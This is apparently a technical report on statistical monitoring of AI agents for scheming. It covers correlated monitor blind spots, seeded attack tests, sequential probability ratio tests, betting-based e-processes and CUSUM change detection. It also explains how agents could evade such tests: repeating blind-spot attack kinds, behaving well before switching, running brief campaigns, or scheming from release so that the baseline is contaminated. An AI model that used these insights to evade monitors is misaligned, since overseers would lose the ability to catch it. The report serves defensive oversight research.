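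Even the best rule for combining models fails when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all would fail on about 2%. Chen attributes the excess to a group of problems that every model fails, much like the kinds of attempt that the half-blind monitor never catches.

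These studies measured forecasts and answers to questions, and their correlations may not carry over to monitoring. Even so, the studies make independence a poor default assumption for a set of AI monitors.

### Shared causes in AI monitoring

Copies of one model are the most obvious source of correlated misses. If a hundred copies receive the same task in similar surroundings, they may well all make the same kind of attempt. With the half-blind monitor, a hundred such attempts together have a 50% chance of raising a flag, while a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly raise one.

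A monitor built from the same model as the agent, or from a close relative, may share the agent's misconceptions. Plausible technical justifications often misled the monitors tested by Storf and colleagues. These could be a particular problem when the monitor and agent are similar, because a justification that the agent judges convincing enough to write may also convince the monitor.

Monitors can also fail together because they depend on the same component. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a project on satellite data in which two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of constants, so comparing them could not reveal errors in that table. The researchers found the errors only when they checked the documentation of the original data. Two AI monitors that read the same incomplete log have the same problem, however different their models are.

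The detection rate is zero for every kind of attempt when no monitor reads the agent's activity. In October 2026, two outside evaluators found that some of OpenAI's internal agent traffic had not been monitored (Rein and Kaufman 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR). Gaps like this limit detection even if no agent knows about them. If 5% of tasks run without a monitor and an agent makes all its attempts within one task, at least 5% of campaigns go undetected, regardless of the monitor's quality or the number of attempts. Extending the monitor to the missing 5% of tasks would lower that minimum, but adding a second monitor to the same traffic would not.

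### When attempts vary

All of this assumes that the agent repeats one kind of attempt. If it picks a new kind at random each time, every attempt again has a 10% chance of a flag, and the chance of at least one flag in twenty attempts returns to the original 88%. The table shows what happens when the agent spreads twenty attempts evenly over different numbers of kinds.

| Kinds tried | Attempts of each | Half-blind monitor | Beta(0.1, 0.9) rates |
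|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 49% | 31% |
| 2 | 10 | 69% | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 83% | 66% |
| 10 | 2 | 86% | 79% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% | 88% |

With the half-blind monitor, an agent that tries five kinds of attempt restores most of the chance of a catch that is lost when it repeats one kind. This is a serious point in favour of the original argument, because an agent whose attempts keep failing has a reason to try something else. An agent also has to vary its attempts somewhat when its campaign has several different steps. The defender is worst off when the agent's approach fails often enough to need many repetitions but seems promising enough for the agent to keep using it.

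Variety helps only if the monitor misses different kinds of attempt for different reasons. Twenty different techniques used on an unmonitored system all have a detection rate of zero and count as one kind. They also count as one kind if the monitor misses them all because it accepts the same excuse each time.

### Estimating correlation from seeded cases

Seeded attacks can reveal correlation as well as the average detection rate, provided overseers repeat each kind. Suppose they write ten transcripts of each of 100 kinds of attack, and the monitor flags 100 of the 1,000. If every transcript had the same 10% chance, the number of flags per kind would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.9. With *m* transcripts of each kind, an average detection rate *d* and a correlation *ρ* between transcripts of the same kind, the variance is

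*md*(1 − *d*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If the observed variance is 1.8, twice the value under independence, *ρ* is 1/9, the same as for the half-blind monitor. With the beta rates, *ρ* would be 1/2 and the variance about 5. The transcripts have to be different examples of the same kind, because running the monitor ten times on one transcript measures only how much its scores vary at random.

Correlation also makes seeded tests less precise than they look. Kohli's formula divides the number of judges by the last factor in the variance. The earlier range of 71% to 87%, for a monitor that flags 80 of 100 seeded attacks, holds only if the cases are independent. If the 100 cases are ten examples each of ten kinds, with a correlation of 1/2 between examples of the same kind, they carry about as much information as 18 independent cases, and the range widens to roughly 57% to 92%. Testers who want to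 estimate the average rate should therefore seed many kinds a few times each, though finding blind spots takes more repetitions of each kind.

Even an exact correlation does not determine the chance of catching a long campaign. If flag rates follow a beta distribution with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 7.2, they have the same 10% average as the half-blind monitor and the same correlation of 1/9. Yet after twenty attempts of one kind, the chance of a flag is 66% with the beta rates and 49% with the half-blind monitor. After 100 attempts, it is 89% and 50%. Chen similarly proves that the pairwise correlations among three or more models do not determine how often all of them fail together.

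Testers therefore need to look for kinds that the monitor never flags, which takes many repetitions. If the monitor flags none of twenty examples of one kind, its detection rate for that kind could still be as high as 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 examples without a flag. Overseers don't have to wait for 300 misses before trying to improve the monitor on a kind it has missed twenty times in a row.

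If the monitor flags at least one example of each of 100 kinds of misbehavior, we can be 95% confident that no more than 3% of such kinds always escape it. That bound holds only if the 100 kinds are a random sample of what agents would try, and testers can sample only from kinds they have thought of. Butler and Finelli reached a stricter conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, at the extremely low failure rates such software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

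## Adding up weak evidence: sequential tests

The monitors described so far judge each action or run separately, so a mildly suspicious score has no effect unless it crosses the threshold. Overseers can also add up the evidence in an agent's whole record. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an innocent agent's actions and 5% of a scheming agent's. If one agent in a million is scheming, a single flag raises the odds to only about five in a million, which is too low to justify a reviewer's time. Over 1,000 actions, though, the innocent agent collects about ten flags and the scheming agent about fifty. A record with fifty flags is about 10¹⁸ times as probable for the scheming agent as for the innocent one.

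### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) computes this sum as the actions arrive and stops once the total is large enough. It compares two hypotheses, each of which assigns an exact probability to every observation. In the example, the hypotheses are flag rates of 1% and 5%.

After each action, the test multiplies a running product by that action's likelihood ratio, which is 0.05/0.01 = 5 for a flagged action and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, for an unflagged one. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a flag adds 1.61 and an unflagged action subtracts 0.041, so 39 unflagged actions cancel one flag.

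Overseers choose two error rates in advance: α, the chance of raising an alarm on an innocent agent, and β, the chance of clearing a scheming one. The test continues while the product stays between two limits:

- At (1 − β)/α or above, it raises an alarm.
- At β/(1 − α) or below, it clears the agent.

Every record that ends in an alarm is at least *A* times as probable if the agent is scheming as if it is innocent, where *A* is the upper limit. The same is therefore true of the total probability of these records, which is 1 − β for a scheming agent and α for an innocent one. So 1 − β is at least *A*α, and *A* is at most (1 − β)/α. Wald set the limit equal to this bound, which gives error rates very close to the chosen ones. The same argument about records that end in clearance gives the lower limit.

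The limits depend only on the error rates the overseers choose. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, they are 900 and about 0.1. The monitor's quality determines how long the test takes to reach one of them.

### How long the test takes

Wald's identity gives the average length of the test. If a sum grows by independent steps with the same average, and the rule for stopping does not look ahead, then

average total at the end = average number of steps × average step.

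For a scheming agent, the average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio gained per observation:

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 ≈ 0.041 nats.

Suppose the overseers raise alarms but never clear anyone, so β is zero and the upper limit is 1/α. For a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000, the total has to reach ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which takes about 167 actions on average. For 1 in a million, it takes about 335. The true averages are higher by up to 39 actions, because the last flag usually carries the total past the limit.

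The test can therefore reduce the chance of a false alarm a thousandfold by running twice as long. This is a much better tradeoff than overseers get with single actions, where a stricter threshold eliminates most of their detection rate.

With both limits in place, at α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the same formula gives an average of about 143 actions to reach a decision for a scheming agent and 93 for an innocent one. A fixed-length test needs about 280 actions for the same error rates, and it raises an alarm if the monitor flags ten or more. Wald's test is quicker because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. But a cleared agent may start to misbehave later, and catching that calls for a different test.

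Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution, which must be one of the two in the hypotheses. It concerns averages, so an individual test can still run for a long time.

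The test can miss an agent that matches neither hypothesis, even if the agent isn't trying to evade it. If the monitor flags 2.5% of the agent's actions, the evidence from flagged and unflagged actions roughly cancels out on average. Below that rate, the total evidence drifts towards clearing the agent, even if the monitor flags its actions twice as often as an innocent agent's.

The test may also be too slow, even though it is optimal. If each action has a 1% chance of completing the harm, a test with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000 raises the alarm in time in only about a quarter of cases. If each action has a 0.1% chance, it does so in about 84%. Sequential tests therefore suit campaigns that need hundreds of actions, but do little to prevent harm that takes one or two.

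### Adding up compared with a stricter threshold

The alternative is to wait for a single action suspicious enough to justify an alarm on its own. Suppose overseers watch 280 actions and accept a total false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000. Raising an alarm at the tenth flag catches about 90% of scheming agents. A single-action threshold requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 280,000 per action. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier extrapolation from METR's figures, that threshold catches only about 2% of them.

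A threshold that works well for single alarms can also be the wrong one for adding up evidence. The next table uses the invented monitor and its three thresholds from the start of the report, and assumes that every action of the scheming agent is an attempt. The last row replaces the flag with the score itself, sorted into four bands (up to 50, 50 to 70, 70 to 90, and above 90).

| What the test adds up | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Evidence per attempt, in nats | Attempts to reach 1 in 1,000 |
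|---|---|---|---|
| Flags above 90 | 100 | 0.37 | 19 |
| Flags above 70 | 15 | 0.58 | 12 |
| Flags above 50 | 6 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Scores in four bands | – | 1.00 | 7 |

The strictest threshold gives the most convincing flags but the least evidence per attempt, because it misses nine attempts in ten. The loosest flags a tenth of all innocent actions, which is too many for an alarm, but it is the best of the three for a running total. Using the score bands is better still, because even a score between 50 and 70 is 3.75 times as probable for an attempt as for an innocent action. Overseers who keep only the alarms lose this evidence.

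Adding up evidence across runs could also make today's monitors more useful. At the rates METR measured for reward hacking, 87% detection and 5% false alarms, each flagged run multiplies the odds that an agent is cheating by 17.4. Four flagged runs multiply the odds by about 92,000, or by about 12,500 if the agent also has one unflagged run. Both figures exceed a limit of 10,000. This assumes that a cheating agent cheats in every run and that the monitor's errors are independent across runs.

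Evidence accumulates much more slowly when attempts are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 41% of attempts and 1% of innocent actions. If a tenth of an agent's actions are attempts, the monitor flags 5% of all its actions, as in the main example, and the test needs about 167 actions, including 17 attempts. If only one action in a hundred is an attempt, the monitor flags 1.4% of all actions, and the test needs about 9,600 actions, including 96 attempts. The agent gets more than five times as many attempts before the alarm because the innocent actions between them add noise to the total.

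### Catching port scanners

Wald's test has worked on real network traffic, where it was used to detect port scans. In a port scan, an attacker outside a network tries many of its addresses to find machines with services to attack. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes how to detect scanners by their failed connections. Scanners do not know the network, so most of their connections fail because nothing answers, while legitimate users mostly connect to servers that exist.

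Their test records whether each outside computer's first connection to each new local address succeeds. They assumed a success rate of 80% for legitimate users and 20% for scanners, so each failure multiplies the odds of a scan by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides them by 4. With both error rates set at 1%, the upper limit is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three failures give 64 and four give 256, so the test raises an alarm once failures outnumber successes by four, and clears the computer once successes lead by the same margin.

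Jung and colleagues used eight one-day connection logs from two research laboratories, six to develop the test and two to evaluate it. The larger evaluation log, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contained 15.6 million inbound connections from 190,928 outside computers. The laboratory's existing detector, Bro, flagged a computer after it had tried 20 local addresses, and found 122 scanners that day. The smaller log came from the International Computer Science Institute, where Bro found seven scanners.

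The new test caught all 129 of these scanners, after an average of about four addresses. It missed 11 of 83 computers known to carry web worms, because they had tried too few addresses for the test to reach a decision. At Berkeley Lab it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 computers that the researchers considered benign, or 1.2%, slightly more than the intended 1%. Of these, 29 were web crawlers, which really do scan the site, or proxies, which pass on requests from many users. At the other laboratory it flagged none of 96 benign computers. The researchers found this encouraging, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag none of 96 more than a third of the time.

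The next table compares three detectors on the Berkeley Lab log, leaving out worm-infected computers and others that Bro did not check for scanning. Snort, another widely used detector, raised an alarm when a computer contacted five addresses within a minute.

| Detector | Scanners caught | Alarms that were real | Average addresses tried before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
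| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

The first column makes the sequential test look better than it is. Nobody had labelled most of the computers in the log, so the researchers counted an unlabelled one as a suspected scanner if at least 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to answer. The test relies on the same property, and the researchers admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The evidence for the gain in speed is stronger. On the scanners that Bro had already identified, the new test needed 4.0 addresses on average, while Bro needed 21.4.

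The test needed only about four addresses to flag real scanners, fewer than its theory predicts, because almost all of their connections failed, far more than the assumed 80%. Wald's formula gives an average of 5.4 addresses, and the exact figure under the assumed rates is 6.6, because the product has to reach 256 to pass 99. The cautious assumption did little harm here, since scanners and legitimate users behave so differently. Under the assumed rates, each connection provides 0.83 nats of evidence, about twenty times as much as an action in the AI example.

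Better detection also created a problem with the alarm budget. In one day at Berkeley Lab, the test flagged nearly 14,000 computers, most of them probably infected with worms, but the laboratory's blocking system could not cope with thousands of new blocks a day. Almost all of these alarms were real, so a lower false-positive rate would not have helped. Blocking was still worthwhile, because the laboratory reported that attackers usually broke into one of its machines within hours when blocking failed, and within days or weeks when it worked.

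Later researchers adapted the method to worms, which spread by scanning from machines they have already infected. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined an improved sequential test with limits on how fast a machine can make new connections, which reduce the damage before the test reaches a result. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applied a sequential test to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations.

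Xinjia Chen objected that the original test has no maximum length and is optimal only if the true success rate equals one of the two assumed rates. In *New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners*, Chen (2012) proposed a test with a guaranteed maximum number of observations, and a version with a third verdict, "marginal", for computers whose success rates fall between the two assumed rates. In a numerical comparison with success rates of 10% and 15%, the new test needed far fewer connections, but Chen did not try it on real traffic. A third verdict would suit AI monitoring, where overseers could give an agent with an ambiguous record fewer permissions instead of having to either raise an alarm or clear it.

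### Betting against innocence

Wald's test requires an exact description of how a scheming agent behaves, which overseers do not have. A newer family of methods keeps the guarantee against false alarms without needing that description. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these methods through a betting game.

A bettor starts with $1 and bets, before each action, that the monitor will flag it. The odds are fair if the agent is innocent. In the main example, the bettor's money grows fivefold after a flag and shrinks to 96% after an unflagged action. If the true flag rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

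0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 1,

or exactly 1 without the rounding. The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, so the bettor's money equals the running product.

Bets on an agent's behavior can be set up so that they are fair if the agent is innocent. Nobody can then expect to profit, whatever their strategy and whenever they stop, so if a bettor's money keeps growing, the agent is probably not innocent. An e-process is a running evidence score that works the same way. It is never negative, and if the agent is innocent, its expected value is at most one no matter when the test stops.

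Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. If an e-process starts at 1 and the agent is innocent, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and stops on reaching $1,000. If the bettor reached $1,000 with more than one innocent agent in 1,000, the average final amount would exceed $1, which is impossible with fair bets.

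Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm across all possible looks at the score, so overseers may check it after every action and may stop early or extend the test for any reason. With an ordinary significance test, each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. Someone who tests at the 5% level and looks five times at regular intervals has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain.

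This solves the problem of false alarms that compound over a session. In the earlier example of ten million sessions, a monitor that judged single actions needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million to stay within 1,000 false alarms. An e-process with a limit of 10,000 gives the same guarantee for sessions of any length. In the main example, a scheming agent reaches that limit after about 223 actions. If the number of sessions doubles, overseers can double the limit to keep the number of false alarms constant, and the agent reaches the new limit only 17 actions later.

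The bettor also does not need to know how the agent will misbehave. One option is to split the stake among several flag rates, which statisticians call a mixture. For example, the bettor could put a third on a flag rate of 2%, a third on 5% and a third on 20%. Each part is an e-process, and so is their sum. If the true rate is 5%, that third has to grow from 33 cents to $1,000, which takes at most 27 more actions than betting everything on 5%. If the true rate is 2.5%, a single bet on 5% makes no progress on average, but the bet on 2% brings the total to $1,000 after about 1,100 actions. The bettor can instead estimate the flag rate from earlier actions and adjust each bet, as long as the bet is placed before the next result arrives.

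### Sequential tests of AI agents and models

The closest application to agent monitoring is *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to stop agents early when they are on course for a wrong answer, rather than to detect malice. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. The method estimates how much more probable the sequence of scores so far is for a failing task than for a successful one, and ends the task when this ratio gets too high. A false alarm here means stopping a task that would have succeeded.

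The researchers estimated the ratios by fitting simple statistical models to a few hundred finished tasks. On two of the three datasets in their main comparison, a version of the limit from Ville's inequality produced more false alarms than permitted. This was probably because the estimated ratios were not exact, and an e-process built from wrong probabilities is no longer a fair bet.

To fix this, they set the limit from data. They recorded the highest ratio that each successful task in a separate sample reached, then chose a limit that few of these ratios exceeded. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%.

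| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with a simple cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratios with a version of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a limit set from data | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratios with a limit set from data (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

On a set of mathematics problems, with a permitted rate of 30%, the method took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing task, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Stopping early also saved computation. In one setting, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

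These false-alarm rates are acceptable when a false alarm only wastes a task, but they are thousands of times too high for a company that looks for scheming among millions of runs. Setting the limit from data also takes a large sample when the target rate is low. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues needs at least 30,000 successful tasks, as many as measuring the rate directly would take. Ville's limit needs no such sample, but it holds only if the probabilities are right.

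Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid estimating the innocent distribution. They test whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version, for instance after further training. Both versions answer the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, converts each rating *b* into a number *φ*(*b*) between −½ and ½. The bettor's money is then multiplied by

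1 + *φ*(rating of the old version) − *φ*(rating of the new version).

If the two versions behave alike, the last two terms cancel on average and the bet is fair, whatever their shared behaviour looks like.

The researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The test needed fewer prompts when the difference was more obvious. In nearly all runs, 100 prompts were enough to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translated much better.

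Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only on a rare trigger. It also needs a reliable score for the behaviour, which is hard to design for deception or sandbagging. And a comparison with an earlier version can detect only changes, so it would miss scheming that was already present in that version.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies agents that play the same game repeatedly. The innocent hypothesis is that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which none could gain by changing strategy alone. After each round, the test takes what a player earned and subtracts what another action would have earned. It then multiplies the bettor's money by 1 − *λX*, where *X* is this difference and *λ* sets the size of the bet. In equilibrium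 *X* is zero or positive on average, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. The test therefore doesn't require knowledge of the players' strategies, but it does require knowledge of what the actions they did not take would have earned.

In a second version, the overseers know the strategy that an agent should follow and test whether it does. The detection time is then roughly the logarithm of the limit, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Wald's test. When an agent departs from its strategy in only a small share of its moves, this divergence shrinks with the square of that share, so an agent that departs half as often takes four times as long to detect. Simulations of a simple football game followed this rule, as did a simulated chase in which the detector was not given the departure rate and so used a mixture. The games were small and had exact rules, whereas nobody can write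 down the strategy an honest coding agent should follow.

Overseers can also use e-processes to test the monitor itself. Testers usually try a few cases, look at the failures and choose the next cases accordingly, which invalidates ordinary statistics. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets auditors work this way and still draw valid conclusions. The method tests the hypothesis that the system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. Before each case, the auditor picks a group and bets that the system will do badly on it.

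Suppose an auditor suspects that a monitor is blind to some kind of attempt. To test the hypothesis that the monitor catches at least half of every kind, the auditor starts with $1 and bets on a detection rate of 5%. Each miss multiplies the auditor's money by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so five misses in a row bring it to about $25, past the $20 limit for a 5% false-alarm rate. But each detection cuts the money to a tenth, so an auditor who starts with kinds the monitor detects well soon has almost nothing left. Zhou and colleagues solve this by reserving part of the stake for bets that start later, after the auditor has learned where the weaknesses are.

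They simulated a system that did worse on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew this in advance could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor without that knowledge needed more cases, but did much better than one that sampled all subjects equally. They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

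Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, the auditors with fixed plans often missed the weakness, so the faulty system passed. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. They also prove that no valid test can declare a pass early with useful reliability, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something within the budget. When an audit finds no blind spots in a monitor, the strength of that evidence depends on the auditor's skill.

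### When the innocent rate is wrong

All these guarantees concern innocent agents, so they depend on how well overseers know innocent behaviour. This dependence is the main objection to sequential tests, because a mistake about innocent behaviour may barely matter for one action, but its effect grows with every further action.

In the main example, with a limit of 1,000, suppose the monitor flags 2% of innocent actions instead of the assumed 1%. The chance that an innocent agent ever sets off an alarm rises from at most 0.1% to between 10% and 16%. If the true rate is 3%, the evidence against an innocent agent grows on average, and an agent that works for long enough is certain to set off a false alarm, after about 830 actions on average. A single-action monitor with the same error would raise three times as many false alarms as planned, but it would not flag every innocent agent.

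Innocent behaviour also varies between agents and over time. An agent that carries out authorised security tests will set off far more flags than one that edits documents, so a flag rate averaged over both is wrong for each. New tools, new tasks and new versions of the model can all change the rate. Port-scan detection faced the same difficulty. Alsaleh and van Oorschot returned to the method in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011) because many networks now add and remove machines and services all the time, so a legitimate user's connection may fail simply because a server has gone.

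The simplest response is to assume a higher innocent rate than the data suggest. If overseers assume 2% and bet on 5%, the guarantee holds for every true rate up to 2%. But a scheming agent with a flag rate of 5% then takes about 424 actions to reach the limit instead of 167. Jung and colleagues made a similar choice. Almost none of their benign users ever had a failed connection, but they assumed a failure rate of 20% to avoid flagging crawlers and proxies.

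A second reply is to measure innocent behaviour while the test runs. Richter and colleagues do this by giving both versions of a model the same prompts, so a change in the prompts affects both. Their test also ignores differences below a chosen size. Overseers of agents could give some of the same tasks to a model they trust and compare the flag rates. This works only if the trusted model is capable enough to do the tasks in a similar way, and running every task twice doubles the cost.

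Neither reply deals with false alarms that come in clusters. Wald's formulas assume independent observations. An e-process makes a somewhat weaker assumption, that after any history, the chance of the monitor flagging an innocent agent's next action is no higher than the assumed rate. Real monitors break this condition when one harmless habit repeatedly sets off the same alarm. In the main example, five flags in a row multiply the odds by 3,125, enough to pass a limit of 1,000, even if all five have the same innocent cause.

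The port-scan test partly avoids this problem by counting only the first connection to each address, so a user who keeps retrying a dead server adds only one failure to the record. An agent monitor could likewise count repeated flags for the same behaviour once, but it would then ignore evidence when an agent really does repeat an attempt. Overseers could also use separate innocent rates for different kinds of task, which would help with security tests but would require many more labelled runs.

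The data on innocent behaviour may include misbehaviour, because overseers usually estimate the innocent flag rate from past traffic and assume that almost all of it was honest. If every copy of a model has been scheming since its release and has been flagged at a rate of 5%, overseers will record 5% as the innocent rate, and the test will find nothing unusual.

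## Detecting a change of behaviour and choosing whose record to add up

Wald's test and the simplest betting scores assume that an agent is either innocent or scheming from its first action. But an agent may behave well for weeks and then start misbehaving after a model update, a new instruction or access to a new system. Statisticians call the moment of the switch a changepoint. Quickest change detection is the problem of raising an alarm soon after the changepoint without raising too many false alarms before it.

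### How good conduct buries later evidence

In the main example, where the monitor flags 1% of an innocent agent's actions and 5% of a scheming agent's, an innocent agent's running total falls by about 0.025 nats per action on average. After 10,000 honest actions it is around −247. If the agent then starts to scheme, the total rises by an average of 0.041 nats per action, but it has to recover the roughly 247 nats it lost before it can reach the limit. The table shows the average wait for a limit of 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

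| Honest actions before the change | Total at the change, in nats | Further actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 167 |
| 100 | −2.5 | 227 |
| 1,000 | −25 | 766 |
| 10,000 | −247 | 6,158 |

Every honest action delays the alarm by about 0.6 actions. If Wald's test also has a lower limit, it does worse, because it clears the agent after about 93 honest actions and monitoring ends. A bettor who has staked everything on a flag rate of 5% has the same problem, with about two billionths of a cent left of the original dollar after 1,000 honest actions.

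### Restarting at zero

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed a remedy for use in factory quality control. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the same running total but sets it back to zero whenever it would fall below zero. If *Z*ₙ is the log likelihood ratio of the *n*th action, the total is

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), with *W*₀ = 0,

and the test raises an alarm when *W*ₙ reaches a limit.

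An agent's total stays at zero until its first flag, however long it has behaved well. One flag raises the total to 1.61 nats, and 39 unflagged actions then bring it back to about zero. With a limit of 13.8 nats, nine flags within 25 actions trigger an alarm, and so do 15 within 265, whatever the agent did before.

The CUSUM total equals the highest total that any starting point in the record would give. The test therefore works as if overseers started a new Wald test before every action and raised an alarm as soon as any of these tests reached the upper limit. They need to store only one number per agent.

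Restarting also helps when the agent's flag rate is lower than expected. At a rate of 2.5%, a plain total does not rise on average. The CUSUM total restarts at zero whenever it would go negative, so it still reaches 13.8 after about 3,100 actions.

### Lorden's formula

Because CUSUM's restart keeps the total from sinking, every innocent agent that works for long enough eventually causes a false alarm. With a plain total, most innocent agents never cause one, because their totals sink out of reach of the limit. Overseers who use CUSUM can't limit the chance that an innocent agent ever causes a false alarm, but they can choose how often false alarms happen.

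The time to false alarm, written γ, is the average number of innocent observations between false alarms. The detection delay is the number of observations between the start of misbehaviour and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes how a higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

A variant of the betting game shows that a limit of ln γ guarantees an average time to false alarm of at least γ. Suppose a bettor receives a new dollar before each action and always stakes everything on a flag rate of 5%. If the agent is innocent, the bets are fair, so after *n* actions the bettor has *n* dollars on average. A bettor who stops on reaching $1 million must therefore wait at least a million actions on average. This game is a detector called the Shiryaev–Roberts test. The CUSUM total tracks only the most successful of the bettor's dollars, so with the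 same limit it cannot raise an alarm sooner than the Shiryaev–Roberts test.

Gary Lorden, an American statistician, published the main result about the delay in 1971. Lorden measured a test by its worst case, meaning the average delay for the least favourable changepoint after the least favourable earlier record. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of exactly zero when the misbehaviour begins. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work, explain how the proof uses the collection of Wald tests. The first alarm from the collection cannot come later than the alarm from the test that happens to start at the changepoint. That test needs to gather ln γ nats, so for large γ the delay is about

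ln γ / *I*,

where *I* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per action once the agent misbehaves. Lorden also proved that no test with the same γ can have a much shorter worst-case delay when γ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides removed the approximation, proving that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every γ, provided that its limit gives a time to false alarm of exactly γ.

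With flag rates of 1% and 5%, *I* is about 0.0413 nats. If γ is one million actions, ln γ is 13.8 and the delay is about 335 actions. Raising γ tenfold adds only about 56 actions to the delay.

The limit of ln γ is higher than necessary, sometimes much higher. In this example it gives about 70 million innocent actions between false alarms instead of one million. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) recommends finding the exact limit by simulation. Here it would be about 9.6 nats, which shortens the average delay to roughly 220 actions. The simple formula is still the best guide to how the delay changes with γ and *I*.

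Lorden's worst case may also be the wrong one for an agent that behaves well for a long time. Halme and Koivunen simulated a noisy signal whose average shifted by half a standard deviation, with γ set to 1,000 for every test. CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the start, but the Shiryaev–Roberts test was faster when the change came later.

A short average delay is of little use if the misbehaviour is brief. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the usual criteria may be unsuitable when a change is temporary and detecting it late would do too much harm. An agent that schemes for 100 actions and then stops would probably escape a test with a delay of 335 actions, and its CUSUM total would soon return to zero. Overseers who expect short campaigns need to maximise the chance of an alarm during the campaign rather than minimise the average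 delay.

The harm may also grow faster the longer the agent continues. Vincent Poor showed in 1998 how to adapt CUSUM when each further action multiplies the harm from delay by a fixed factor. The adapted test adds the logarithm of that factor to the total at every step. If the harm grows by 1% per action, the test adds an extra 0.01 nats each time, and overseers need a higher limit to keep the same γ.

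### Ten thousand agents at once

Even at a rate of one false alarm per million actions, a company that runs many agents can get several false alarms a day. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day triggers one about every 1,000 days, so 10,000 such agents at the same setting trigger about ten a day.

To get back to one false alarm in 1,000 days for the whole company, overseers would need a γ of ten billion for each agent. This raises the limit from 13.8 to 23.0 nats and the delay from 335 to about 558 actions. Overseers can therefore monitor 10,000 times as many agents at the same overall false-alarm rate with a delay two-thirds longer. The extra 223 actions matter little if a campaign takes thousands of actions, but they could easily determine whether overseers catch an agent in time when the margin is already small.

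Overseers may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the number of false alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported agents that are innocent. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this rate is hard to control in continuous monitoring. If no agent ever misbehaves, every report is false. A test with a finite γ will still make a report eventually, so an overseer who waits for the first report has a false discovery rate of 100%, and a larger γ only lengthens the wait.

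Some methods avoid this by raising their limits over time, so that an entirely innocent group of agents may never trigger a report. Halme and Koivunen note that a late change then takes a long time to detect. This makes such methods poorly suited to agents that may start misbehaving after months of good conduct.

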